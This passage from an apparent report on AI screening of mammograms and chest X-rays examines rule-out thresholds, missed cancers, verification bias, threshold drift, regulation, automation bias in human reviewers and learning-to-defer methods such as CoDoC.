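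| Cancers that radiologists had missed among examinations still read | 66 | 129 |
| Change in missed cancers if *g* is 30% | +121 | −9 |
| False recalls avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |

At the looser threshold, 99.7% of the unread examinations are free of cancer, but the rest include 141 of the 716 cancers that the radiologists found, about a fifth. This threshold comes from a standard formula, Youden's J, which picks the score where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, but the formula gives equal weight to missing 1% of the cancers and reading 1% of the healthy examinations. Healthy examinations outnumbered cancers by 131 to 1, so the formula counts one missed cancer as equal to 131 needless readings, a trade-off that few screening programmes would accept.

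The average rates also understate the loss from moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one. At the stricter threshold, a programme misses one cancer it would otherwise have caught for every 1,370 examinations it leaves unread. Among the additional examinations left unread at the looser threshold, it misses one for every 400.

Bernstein and colleagues associate the stricter threshold with no increase in missed cancers, but this depends on the assumption that radiologists will catch 30% of the 129 cancers they used to miss. If they catch none of these, the programme misses 30 more cancers than before. If they catch 10%, it still misses 17 more. They must catch at least 23% to avoid an increase. The next table uses the study's results to show how much the safe amount of rule-out depends on this assumption.

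| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now catch (*g*) | Most examinations that can go unread with no added misses |
|---|---|
| 0% | Under 10% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 53% |

At the looser threshold, the programme would miss more cancers than before, whatever the value of *g*. Even if radiologists caught all 66 cancers they had missed among the remaining examinations, it would still miss 75 more.

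Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is hypothetical and that they do not recommend either threshold. They give three reasons to expect some improvement: radiologists would have fewer examinations to read, cancer would be more common in those examinations, and radiologists would know that the AI had not cleared them. The Córdoba results lend some support. AI-supported readers there found 22% more cancers in the examinations they still read, and the stricter Californian threshold needs an increase of only about 4% to break even. But the Córdoba readers had the AI's help with each image, while in California the improvement is expected to come from the sorting alone.

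Avoiding false recalls is a large benefit. Of the 9,176 healthy women radiologists had recalled, the looser threshold would have spared 63% and the stricter one 27%. At an hour per recall, the 5,803 recalls avoided at the looser threshold would save four times as much radiologist time as the 85,220 readings avoided. But these counts assume that radiologists would still recall the same women among those whose mammograms they read. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that whatever makes readers catch more cancers may also make them raise more false alarms, but the adjusted rate includes only the extra cancers. In Córdoba, false alarms rose overall even though there could be none among the 63.6% of examinations left unread under the AI strategy.

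The two studies also found very different error rates when the same share of examinations was left unread. At 63% unread, the unread examinations in California included 13.5 cancers per 10,000 that screening had caught, compared with 5.5 in Córdoba. The software, the women and the radiologists all differed, so another programme can't rely on either figure.

### Chest X-rays

Hospitals can already buy rule-out software for chest X-rays. According to Sectra's product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink looks for 75 kinds of finding, and it reports and signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the product has European certification for this use. Sectra aims it at departments that handle many chest X-rays and already run a semi-autonomous version.

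Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of such software in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026). The table gives error rates recalculated from their counts for five of the studies. A miss here means any abnormality that the software passed as normal, and many such abnormalities matter much less than a cancer.

| Study | X-rays | Classed as normal by AI | Abnormal among those (false omission rate) | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
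|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive checks | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa checks | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33.3% |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 20,944 | 28.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

The first three false omission rates are nearly identical, but the Indian system missed a third of all the abnormal X-rays and the Moscow system hardly any. Only 0.3% of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, so almost any rule would have produced a low false omission rate. The Danish system, ChestLink, missed only 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, far fewer than the original hospital reports did. But so few of the patients were healthy that it classed just 130 X-rays as normal, including those 10. AuntMinnie reports that it correctly cleared 120 X-rays, only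 7.8% of the total. Rule-out suits settings where most cases are normal, unlike a hospital ward.

The Moscow result is the most impressive but calls for some caution. The review's counts imply that 45% of people at preventive checks had an abnormal X-ray, although the review gives 1% to 20% as the usual range. They also imply that the AI raised no false alarms among 315,201 healthy people. The most likely explanation is that the calculation counted every X-ray the AI passed on to a radiologist as abnormal. That would not change the false omission rate of 0.09%, but it would understate the share of abnormal X-rays the AI missed. If 10% of the X-rays were really abnormal, the AI missed 0.5% of the abnormal ones.

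Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Vasilev also led the Moscow study, which reported a 43.7% cut in costs over five months and proposed a safeguard in which two AI systems examine each X-ray and a radiologist reads it if either finds something. According to the review, this should eliminate clinically significant errors and reduce the saving only to 40.4%. The added cost is small, but a second system would eliminate those errors only if the two systems never missed the same one, and pairs of human readers miss many of the same cancers.

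### When nobody reads the scans, the misses disappear

Researchers could calculate these error rates because they learned the true state of each case from a source other than the AI. Verification bias arises when a test's result determines who gets the check that would expose its mistakes. If Córdoba had left the low-scoring examinations unread, the programme would have missed the 11 cancers among them and recorded 228 cancers and no misses. Some of the 11 would have been found later, as interval cancers or at the next screen two years on. Others might never have been found, because the woman moved away, died of something else or had a tumour that never caused symptoms.

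*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect. The study tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 British examinations. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at the original screen, but 54.1% when the count also included interval cancers and those found at the next screen three years later. The first figure is too high because it counts only cancers that a human reader caught, and the second is too low because many of the later cancers were not visible at the original screen.

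Some studies of rule-out have counted only the cancers found at screening, which makes the AI look more accurate. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found this in two of the six studies that reported the accuracy of AI on screening mammograms. They also describe an earlier study from Córdoba, which tried the cut-off of 7 on 15,987 old examinations. The low-risk group contained 13 cancers, all of them interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If the researchers had counted only the 98 cancers found at screening, they would have reported that the AI missed none.

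The radiologists had missed those 13 cancers too, so the net false omission rate was zero while the gross rate was 11 per 10,000. Once rule-out begins, a programme can still measure the gross rate, but only after years of follow-up. It can no longer calculate the net rate, because nobody knows what a radiologist would have seen on the unread scans. To estimate the net rate, the programme has to have radiologists read a random sample of those scans, and the sample must be large, as the arithmetic for cervical smears showed.

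Follow-up is also incomplete. Kelly and colleagues left out women with neither a later screen nor a recorded cancer, and Bernstein and colleagues left out examinations without a year of follow-up in the same health system. Women who drop out of screening or change hospitals may differ from those who stay. Chest X-rays are even harder to follow up because many patients have no later X-ray scheduled that could reveal a missed abnormality.

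### How a safe threshold drifts

A threshold that was safe when a programme chose it may not stay safe. Kelly and colleagues saw one go wrong within two weeks. They had used old mammograms, mostly from 2016, to test an AI and set a threshold for each of the two screening services. In the winter of 2023–24, they ran the same AI in the background at 12 London screening sites, where it had no influence on women's care.

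| | AI recall rate | First human reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, after the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, after the reset | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the human reader's. At the original thresholds, it was seven or more points above. They reset both thresholds using the first weeks' data, which brought the first service within that limit but left the second more than five points above the human reader. Recall rates varied a lot from week to week, so two weeks of data were an unreliable basis for a new threshold.

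The AI still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as accurately as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old cut-off fell at a different point in the ranking. Newer mammography machines were probably one cause. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on the model it replaced. The mix of women had also changed, and the human readers were recalling women less often.

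In London the error was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls. Rule-out software could instead drift towards scores that are too low, and the symptom would then be less work for everyone. If new equipment halved every score in the Californian data, a cut-off of 0.05 would act like the old cut-off of 0.10. The unread share would rise from 36% to 56%, and the number of caught cancers in the unread pile from 30 to 75.

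A programme that tracked the unread share would notice a jump of that size. But if a change in image processing lowered the scores of cancers alone, the unread share would barely move, because cancers are rare. Even if every cancer in the Californian data fell below the cut-off, the share would rise only from 36.0% to 36.7%. The programme would notice the resulting collapse in recalls and detected cancers, but it could mistake a smaller drop for chance variation, as the calculation for a typical PRAIM site showed.

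Kelly and colleagues had to judge the threshold by recall rates because cancer outcomes were not yet available, and a rule-out programme would have the same problem. Eight years separated the data they used to set the threshold from the women they applied it to, so a programme that recalibrates often should see smaller shifts. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues also call for continuous surveillance of the AI and automated checks of image quality. The image checks matter because a radiologist who reads a mammogram also notices if it is blurred or badly positioned.

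### Where the law allows it

In the European Union, a company can sell rule-out software once an approved body has certified it as a medical device for that purpose. ChestLink is certified for chest X-rays. Vara's certificate was the first for mammograms, and it covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. Certification for one use does not extend to another. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its European certificate nor its American clearance covers the autonomous use tested in Córdoba.

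A CE mark permits a product's sale but does not require any screening programme to change its rules. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) explains that national guidelines set those rules. Some of these guidelines forbid leaving mammograms unread by a human. Britain, which is outside the EU, requires two human readers.

The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Vara presents its monitoring system as a way to meet this requirement, although people would oversee the examinations as a whole without seeing each one. Regulators have not yet applied the requirement to such a system.

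No product is cleared in the United States to report screening mammograms without a radiologist. American law does allow some autonomous diagnosis. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from retinal images without a clinician interpreting them. But the two main American radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations, citing among other reasons the lack of criteria for ensuring that an algorithm works across different sites (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

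The FDA has also refused to exempt radiology AI from review before sale. The petitioners had argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse. The agency replied that the patient's true condition may not be known before the software's error leads to a misdiagnosis, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. This objection is even stronger when no radiologist looks at the image.

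In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during review but does not allow it to sell the product.

Bernstein and colleagues expect that rule-out in the United States would require significant changes in policy and regulation. They suggest that a regulator could require the threshold at which the adjusted false omission rate is zero, after a study has measured how much radiologists actually improve on the remaining examinations. Such a rule would keep the total number of missed cancers constant but change whose cancers are missed. At the stricter Californian threshold, 30 women whose cancers radiologists had caught would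 go undiagnosed, while at least 30 others would be diagnosed earlier.

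## Experiments on reviewers: wrong AI suggestions and rare targets

The safe threshold in California depended on how many more cancers radiologists would find once the easy mammograms were gone, which nobody had measured. Experiments on readers give some idea. In some, researchers show readers wrong AI suggestions and count how often the readers follow them. In others, researchers vary how common the target is.

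### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Automation complacency means checking less carefully because the machine is usually right. A radiologist who notices a suspicious shadow but dismisses it because the AI rated the breast normal shows automation bias, while one who misses the shadow because they only glanced at the image shows complacency.

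Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap, because both depend on how people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias can make people act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

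Giving reviewers fewer competing tasks might reduce complacency, but it would do little to help a reviewer who has studied the image and still defers to the AI.

### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that was presented as an AI's but chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

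| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no readings done without AI for comparison. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of cases correctly without AI, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring grades can lead to the same care.

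Sánchez warns against applying the figures to practice, because the AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and the AI's 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. It is hard to say which way the high error rate biases the result. Readers who see many wrong suggestions have more chances to become wary, so rarer errors might be even harder to catch.

The AI's error rate affects overall accuracy. With 30% of suggestions wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of the mammograms correctly. If 2% had been wrong and they had responded in the same way, the figure would have been 78.5%. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, so the value of review depends on the last column of the table. In a later study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in around a third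 of cases.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real AI, made by Lunit. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with the AI's marks. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI's marks to 39% with them.

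Eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations a second on the cancers the AI had missed when they read with AI, and 0.47 when they read without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, attributes the lost cancers to this difference (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers that readers had found unaided. They may have seen many of those cancers and decided against recall, which would be automation bias more than complacency.

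Surprisingly, readers recalled fewer healthy women after seeing the AI's false marks. On 14 healthy mammograms where the AI had marked something, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers flagged without AI and only two flagged with it. The AI's marks there had low scores, 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Or readers may simply have been less willing to recall anyone in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. The design cannot rule this out, because all ten used the AI in the second session.

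An AI whose errors mislead readers can still help them on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and ranked cancers above healthy breasts more accurately with AI than without it. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that with AI they looked longer at the lesions (5.4 seconds against 4.4) and directly examined less of the breast (9.5% against 11.1%). Searching this way is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but it risks missing a cancer the AI has not marked.

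Some experts do resist false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI mark. Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the falsely marked spots had no aneurysm. With AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both with and without AI. The AI still helped the inexperienced readers overall, because they found every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it.

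This is weak evidence that experience protects people, because each group had only three readers. It also concerns false marks, whereas the experienced British readers did badly on cancers that had no mark. Many of Kim's readers assumed a commercial product must have high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

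Readers may also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers, reviewing marks made sometimes by an AI and sometimes by a person. The study team included the AI's maker. The table shows what the second readers did, with AI and human first readers combined.

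| First reader's decision | Number | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Correctly flagged a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly passed a healthy breast | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers removed 213 errors and added 68. When the first decision was wrong, they were about twice as likely to overturn it if it came from the AI than if it came from a person. The difference came mainly from false alarms, and some of the AI's false alarms were easy to recognise. Readers corrected 63% of its marks on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The AI's errors may therefore have been more obvious than people's. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice impaired physicians' performance about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

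### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 in laboratory searches with no time limit, so lapses of attention during a fixed viewing time cannot explain it. The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target and give up sooner when they have not found one.

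Demanding stronger evidence is often sensible. Suppose a reader wants to recall every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer, which is odds of 1 to 19. The odds after seeing the image are

*odds of cancer = odds before seeing the image × strength of the evidence*

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely such an image is in a woman with cancer than in a healthy woman. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the odds beforehand are 1 to 166, so the reader should recall a woman only if the strength is about 9 or more. If half the women have cancer, the odds beforehand are even, and she should recall a woman even if the image is 19 times more likely in a healthy one. A reader who applies this rule will catch more cancers in the second pile and also raise many more false alarms. Giving up sooner is harder to justify, because a reader who stops before reaching the lesion has no evidence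 to weigh.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but the six laboratory readers missed an average of only 12%. False alarms were more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but that difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were clearly visible.

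The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real. But laboratory readers could be more willing to flag a case at any prevalence, because their false alarms don't worry a real woman or use up appointments.

Reviewers may also be more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined millions of searches in an airport-security game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect unfamiliarity with the rare items. Mitroff and Biggs note that architectural distortion, a sign of possible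 breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

### The same mammograms in a richer pile

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined both cancer prevalence and AI advice. They used 758 mammograms from routine screening at a Swedish hospital between 2010 and 2013, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Three radiologists went through the full procedure of two readings and a consensus discussion twice, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's AI. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer.

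| | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 61% | 98% |
| Half-cancer pile, no AI | 307 | 124 | 81% | 67% |
| Half-cancer pile, with AI | 284 | 53 | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone (flags) | 261 | 15 | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study's radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers and raised 118 more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. This is plausible, but the original readers were also different people, and their decisions affected real women. They knew about any symptoms and could see earlier images. The study's radiologists had no earlier images for comparison, which probably explains some of their false alarms. Two of the three also co-wrote the paper.

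AI support then moved the readers most of the way back towards ordinary screening. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in an ordinary screening population. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. In the individual readings, they changed 168 decisions from suspicious to normal and six from normal to suspicious. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. Readers rarely dropped a strong suspicion, and 161 of the changes to normal were on images that they had given the mildest grade of suspicion.

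The AI also cut the average time for a double reading from 21 to 13 seconds, not counting the time to describe the findings. In the British experiment, by contrast, reading took longer when the AI displayed more marks. The median time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

Whether the AI improved decisions depends on how common cancer is among the cases reviewed. Here it prevented 71 false alarms but led to 23 more missed cancers. That is about three false alarms prevented for each additional missed cancer, which few people would accept. Among 10,000 ordinary screening participants, 60 of them with cancer, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would prevent about 1,860 false alarms and lead to between three and four more missed cancers. That is about 510 false alarms prevented for each additional missed cancer, which some programmes might accept. An AI setting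 suited to ordinary screening can therefore be a bad one for high-risk cases.

### What sorting does to each pile

These experiments suggest that triage changes how well people read the cases it sorts. Readers are likely to catch a larger share of the errors in the hard-looking pile, but also to raise more false alarms there. In the easy-looking pile, they are likely to catch a smaller share of the errors and raise fewer false alarms.

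How much sorting changes prevalence depends on how extreme the sorting is. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Wolfe points out that removing half of all mammograms would only double the prevalence among the rest, from 0.4% to 0.8%. Experiments in which half the examinations contain cancer provide little evidence about the effect of so small a change. Prevalence can rise much more in a small high-risk group. In MASAI's interim results, 28% of the examinations flagged as extra-high risk contained cancer, while the estimate for examinations with a single reader was about 0.1%.

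MASAI is also the best evidence that readers can review a group with a high rate of cancer without raising many more false alarms. Its readers recalled fewer than half of the extra-high-risk women, and false alarms barely rose. Unlike Al-Bazzaz's readers, they knew the risk scores and worked on real patients.

A shift in readers' standards can even be useful. For example, suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and an AI sorts the women into two groups by risk. The high-risk group has 1,000 women, 50 of them with cancer, and the low-risk group has 9,000, ten of them with cancer.

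| | Sensitivity, high and low pile | Specificity, high and low pile | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers do not adjust | 80%, 80% | 97%, 97% | 48 | 298 |
| Readers adjust to each pile | 88%, 60% | 90%, 99% | 50 | 185 |

With the adjustment, readers find more cancers overall with fewer false alarms, but they miss four of the ten cancers in the low-risk pile instead of two, so reviewing that pile is worth even less. Automation bias could reduce the value of that review further, because the AI has rated the cancers in that pile as safe.

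This is a problem for random audits of unread cases. An auditor who knows that the sample comes from cases the AI has cleared will expect to find nothing, and may miss the few errors there. A programme could avoid this by mixing the audit cases into ordinary work and hiding the AI's verdict on every case.

### Countermeasures

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and says this is the available protection that requires the fewest resources. There is little direct evidence for it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and students to judge X-rays of the arm and hand before seeing the AI's heatmap and diagnosis. The AI was deliberately weak, and was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy but did not help when the AI was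 wrong, even though participants had already given an answer. Nobody saw the AI's output first, so the study cannot show whether the order reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. The German safety-net alert uses the same order, but only for suspected misses. Forming an opinion first also takes time, which reduces the saving from AI.

A more promising way to check reviewers is to plant known cases in their ordinary work, as some Welsh cervical laboratories did. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. Evans and colleagues, who planted mammograms among radiologists' ordinary cases, suggest using their method as a routine check on screening readers. No radiologist reported recognising a planted mammogram, but it took a lot of work to create false identities and keep the cases out of official records.

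Small samples also limit what such a check can show. With 15 misses among 50 planted cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the group's miss rate runs from about 19% to 44%. Each radiologist saw around eight planted cases, half of them healthy, which is far too few to judge one person. To measure automation bias, a programme would have to plant cancers that its AI had missed, since readers may do well on the cancers it marks.

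Planted cases might also reduce the prevalence effect by making targets less rare. In a stream of 1,000 mammograms with six cancers, adding 46 planted ones would raise the prevalence to 5% and take each reader about 46 minutes, at a minute per mammogram. False alarms could take more time. If readers then recalled an extra 1% of the healthy women, assessing them would take about ten hours, at the Norwegian allowance of an hour per recall. In Evans's stream, planted cases and real cancers together made up only about 1% of the mammograms, and the miss rate was evidently still high.

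Planting targets may work because of the feedback that follows. In laboratory searches for letters, planted targets followed by feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. A programme that planted only obvious masses might therefore do little to reduce missed distortions. In ordinary screening, readers learn within weeks that a recall was a false alarm but may wait years to learn of a missed cancer. Evans and colleagues mention another laboratory remedy, showing a burst of target-rich images before the real search begins, which would be easy to try at the start of a reading session.

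Training and better displays have less support. After the 2023 experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output, explaining the system's reasoning to users and making them feel accountable (RSNA). The experiments with Lunit's software cast doubt on the first suggestion, because readers saw the AI's scores and still missed cancers they had found without it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained serious errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem. Telling reviewers where a judgement came from is easy and has some support. In Sossavi's study, second readers' error correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

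There is also little reason to expect large gains from shorter sessions. Screening readers in England did not get worse over a batch of about 40 mammograms, and the prevalence effect appears even when people have unlimited time for each image. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when tasks compete, which suggests protecting reviewers from interruptions and other duties instead.

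## CoDoC and learning to defer: computing who should decide each case

Reviewers do better on some cases than on others, and a case that is hard for an AI may be hard for them too. A rule that sorts cases only by the AI's uncertainty ignores this. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, accounts for it by training a system to choose whether the AI or a person should decide each case.

### From the reject rule to the deferral rule

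Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the simplest approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Under Chow's reject rule, a machine hands over the cases it is unsure about:

*hand over if the AI's chance of error > cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error*

If an error costs £100 and handing a case over costs £20, the machine should hand over every case where its chance of error is above 20%.

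This is the best rule if every case costs the same to hand over. But if an X-ray is too blurred for the AI to read, a radiologist may do little better than guess, in which case the hospital has paid for a reading and gained almost nothing.

A better rule gives each case to the AI or a person, whichever has the lower expected loss. The AI's expected loss is its chance of error times the harm an error would do. A person's is calculated the same way, with the cost of their time added.

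*defer if person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < AI's expected loss*

Chow's rule is the special case in which the left-hand side is the same for every case.

Under a fixed review budget, the organisation has already paid for the reviewers' time, so a manager has to choose the cases that make the best use of it. Deferring a case reduces the total expected loss by the AI's expected loss on that case minus the reviewer's. To minimise the total, the manager ranks cases by this gain per minute of review and defers them in order until the time runs out or no remaining case has a positive gain. Gain per minute is the review value from the start of the report, with a deduction for correct outputs that the reviewer would wrongly overturn.

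In this invented example, every error does the same harm and every review takes the same time.

| Case | AI's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Gain from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| C | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| D | 5% | 10% | −5 points |

If the AI decides all four cases, it makes one error on average. With time for one review, the reject rule defers case A, the least certain, which lowers the average to 0.95. Deferring case B instead lowers it to 0.75. With time for two reviews, the reject rule defers A and B, which lowers the average to 0.70, but deferring B and C lowers it to 0.63. A person who decided all four cases would also average 0.63 errors, because they would reduce the expected errors on A by as much as they would increase them on D.

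Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer in 2018. According to Alves and colleagues, they objected that the reject rule ignores how well the person performs, and trained the AI and the deferral rule together, counting the person's errors in the training. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu and colleagues treated the choice of which cases to automate as an optimisation problem that needs estimates of both the algorithm's and the human's error on each case. Minimising the number of errors directly is too hard computationally, so developers minimise a smoother stand-in. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed that the 2018 stand-in did not reliably lead to the best rule, and proposed one that does, given enough data.

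Joint training lets the AI specialise in the cases it will keep, because it is not penalised for mistakes on the cases it defers. Alves and colleagues warn that if reviewers are ill or overloaded, the AI has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

### How CoDoC learns when to defer

Hospitals usually buy AI that they cannot retrain, so they need a deferral rule that works on top of a finished product. Researchers at Google and its partners built one called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease in each past case, without using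 any images.

The method starts from the AI's own threshold. Below it, the AI would pass a mammogram as normal, so a clinician can change the result only by flagging it. That helps if the woman has cancer and harms if she does not. At each score below the threshold, CoDoC therefore defers if

*w × share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians flagged > (1 − w) × share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians flagged*

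The weight *w* sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Above the threshold, the logic reverses because a clinician can change the result only by judging a mammogram normal when the AI would flag it.

Suppose clinicians flagged 5 of the 250 cancers in the data (2%) and 60 of the 12,000 healthy women (0.5%) in one narrow range of scores below the threshold. With *w* at one half, CoDoC would defer cases in this range to clinicians, which would find five more cancers but add 60 false alarms. Equal weights make the same trade-off as Youden's J, which produced the looser threshold in California. A programme that wants to limit false alarms would therefore choose a lower *w*.

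Any narrow range of scores contains few cancers, so CoDoC smooths the counts across neighbouring scores. The German decision-referral simulation instead searched directly for the best pair of thresholds. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small one.

CoDoC usually defers cases with middle scores to clinicians and leaves the extremes to the AI, as Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. This resembles Chow's rule, but the boundaries also depend on how well clinicians did at each score. CoDoC still cannot distinguish two mammograms with the same score, even if a radiologist would find one easy and the other impossible. It therefore handles a cancer that the AI scores very low in the same way as thousands of healthy cases with that score.

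### What CoDoC achieved on old data

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
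| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
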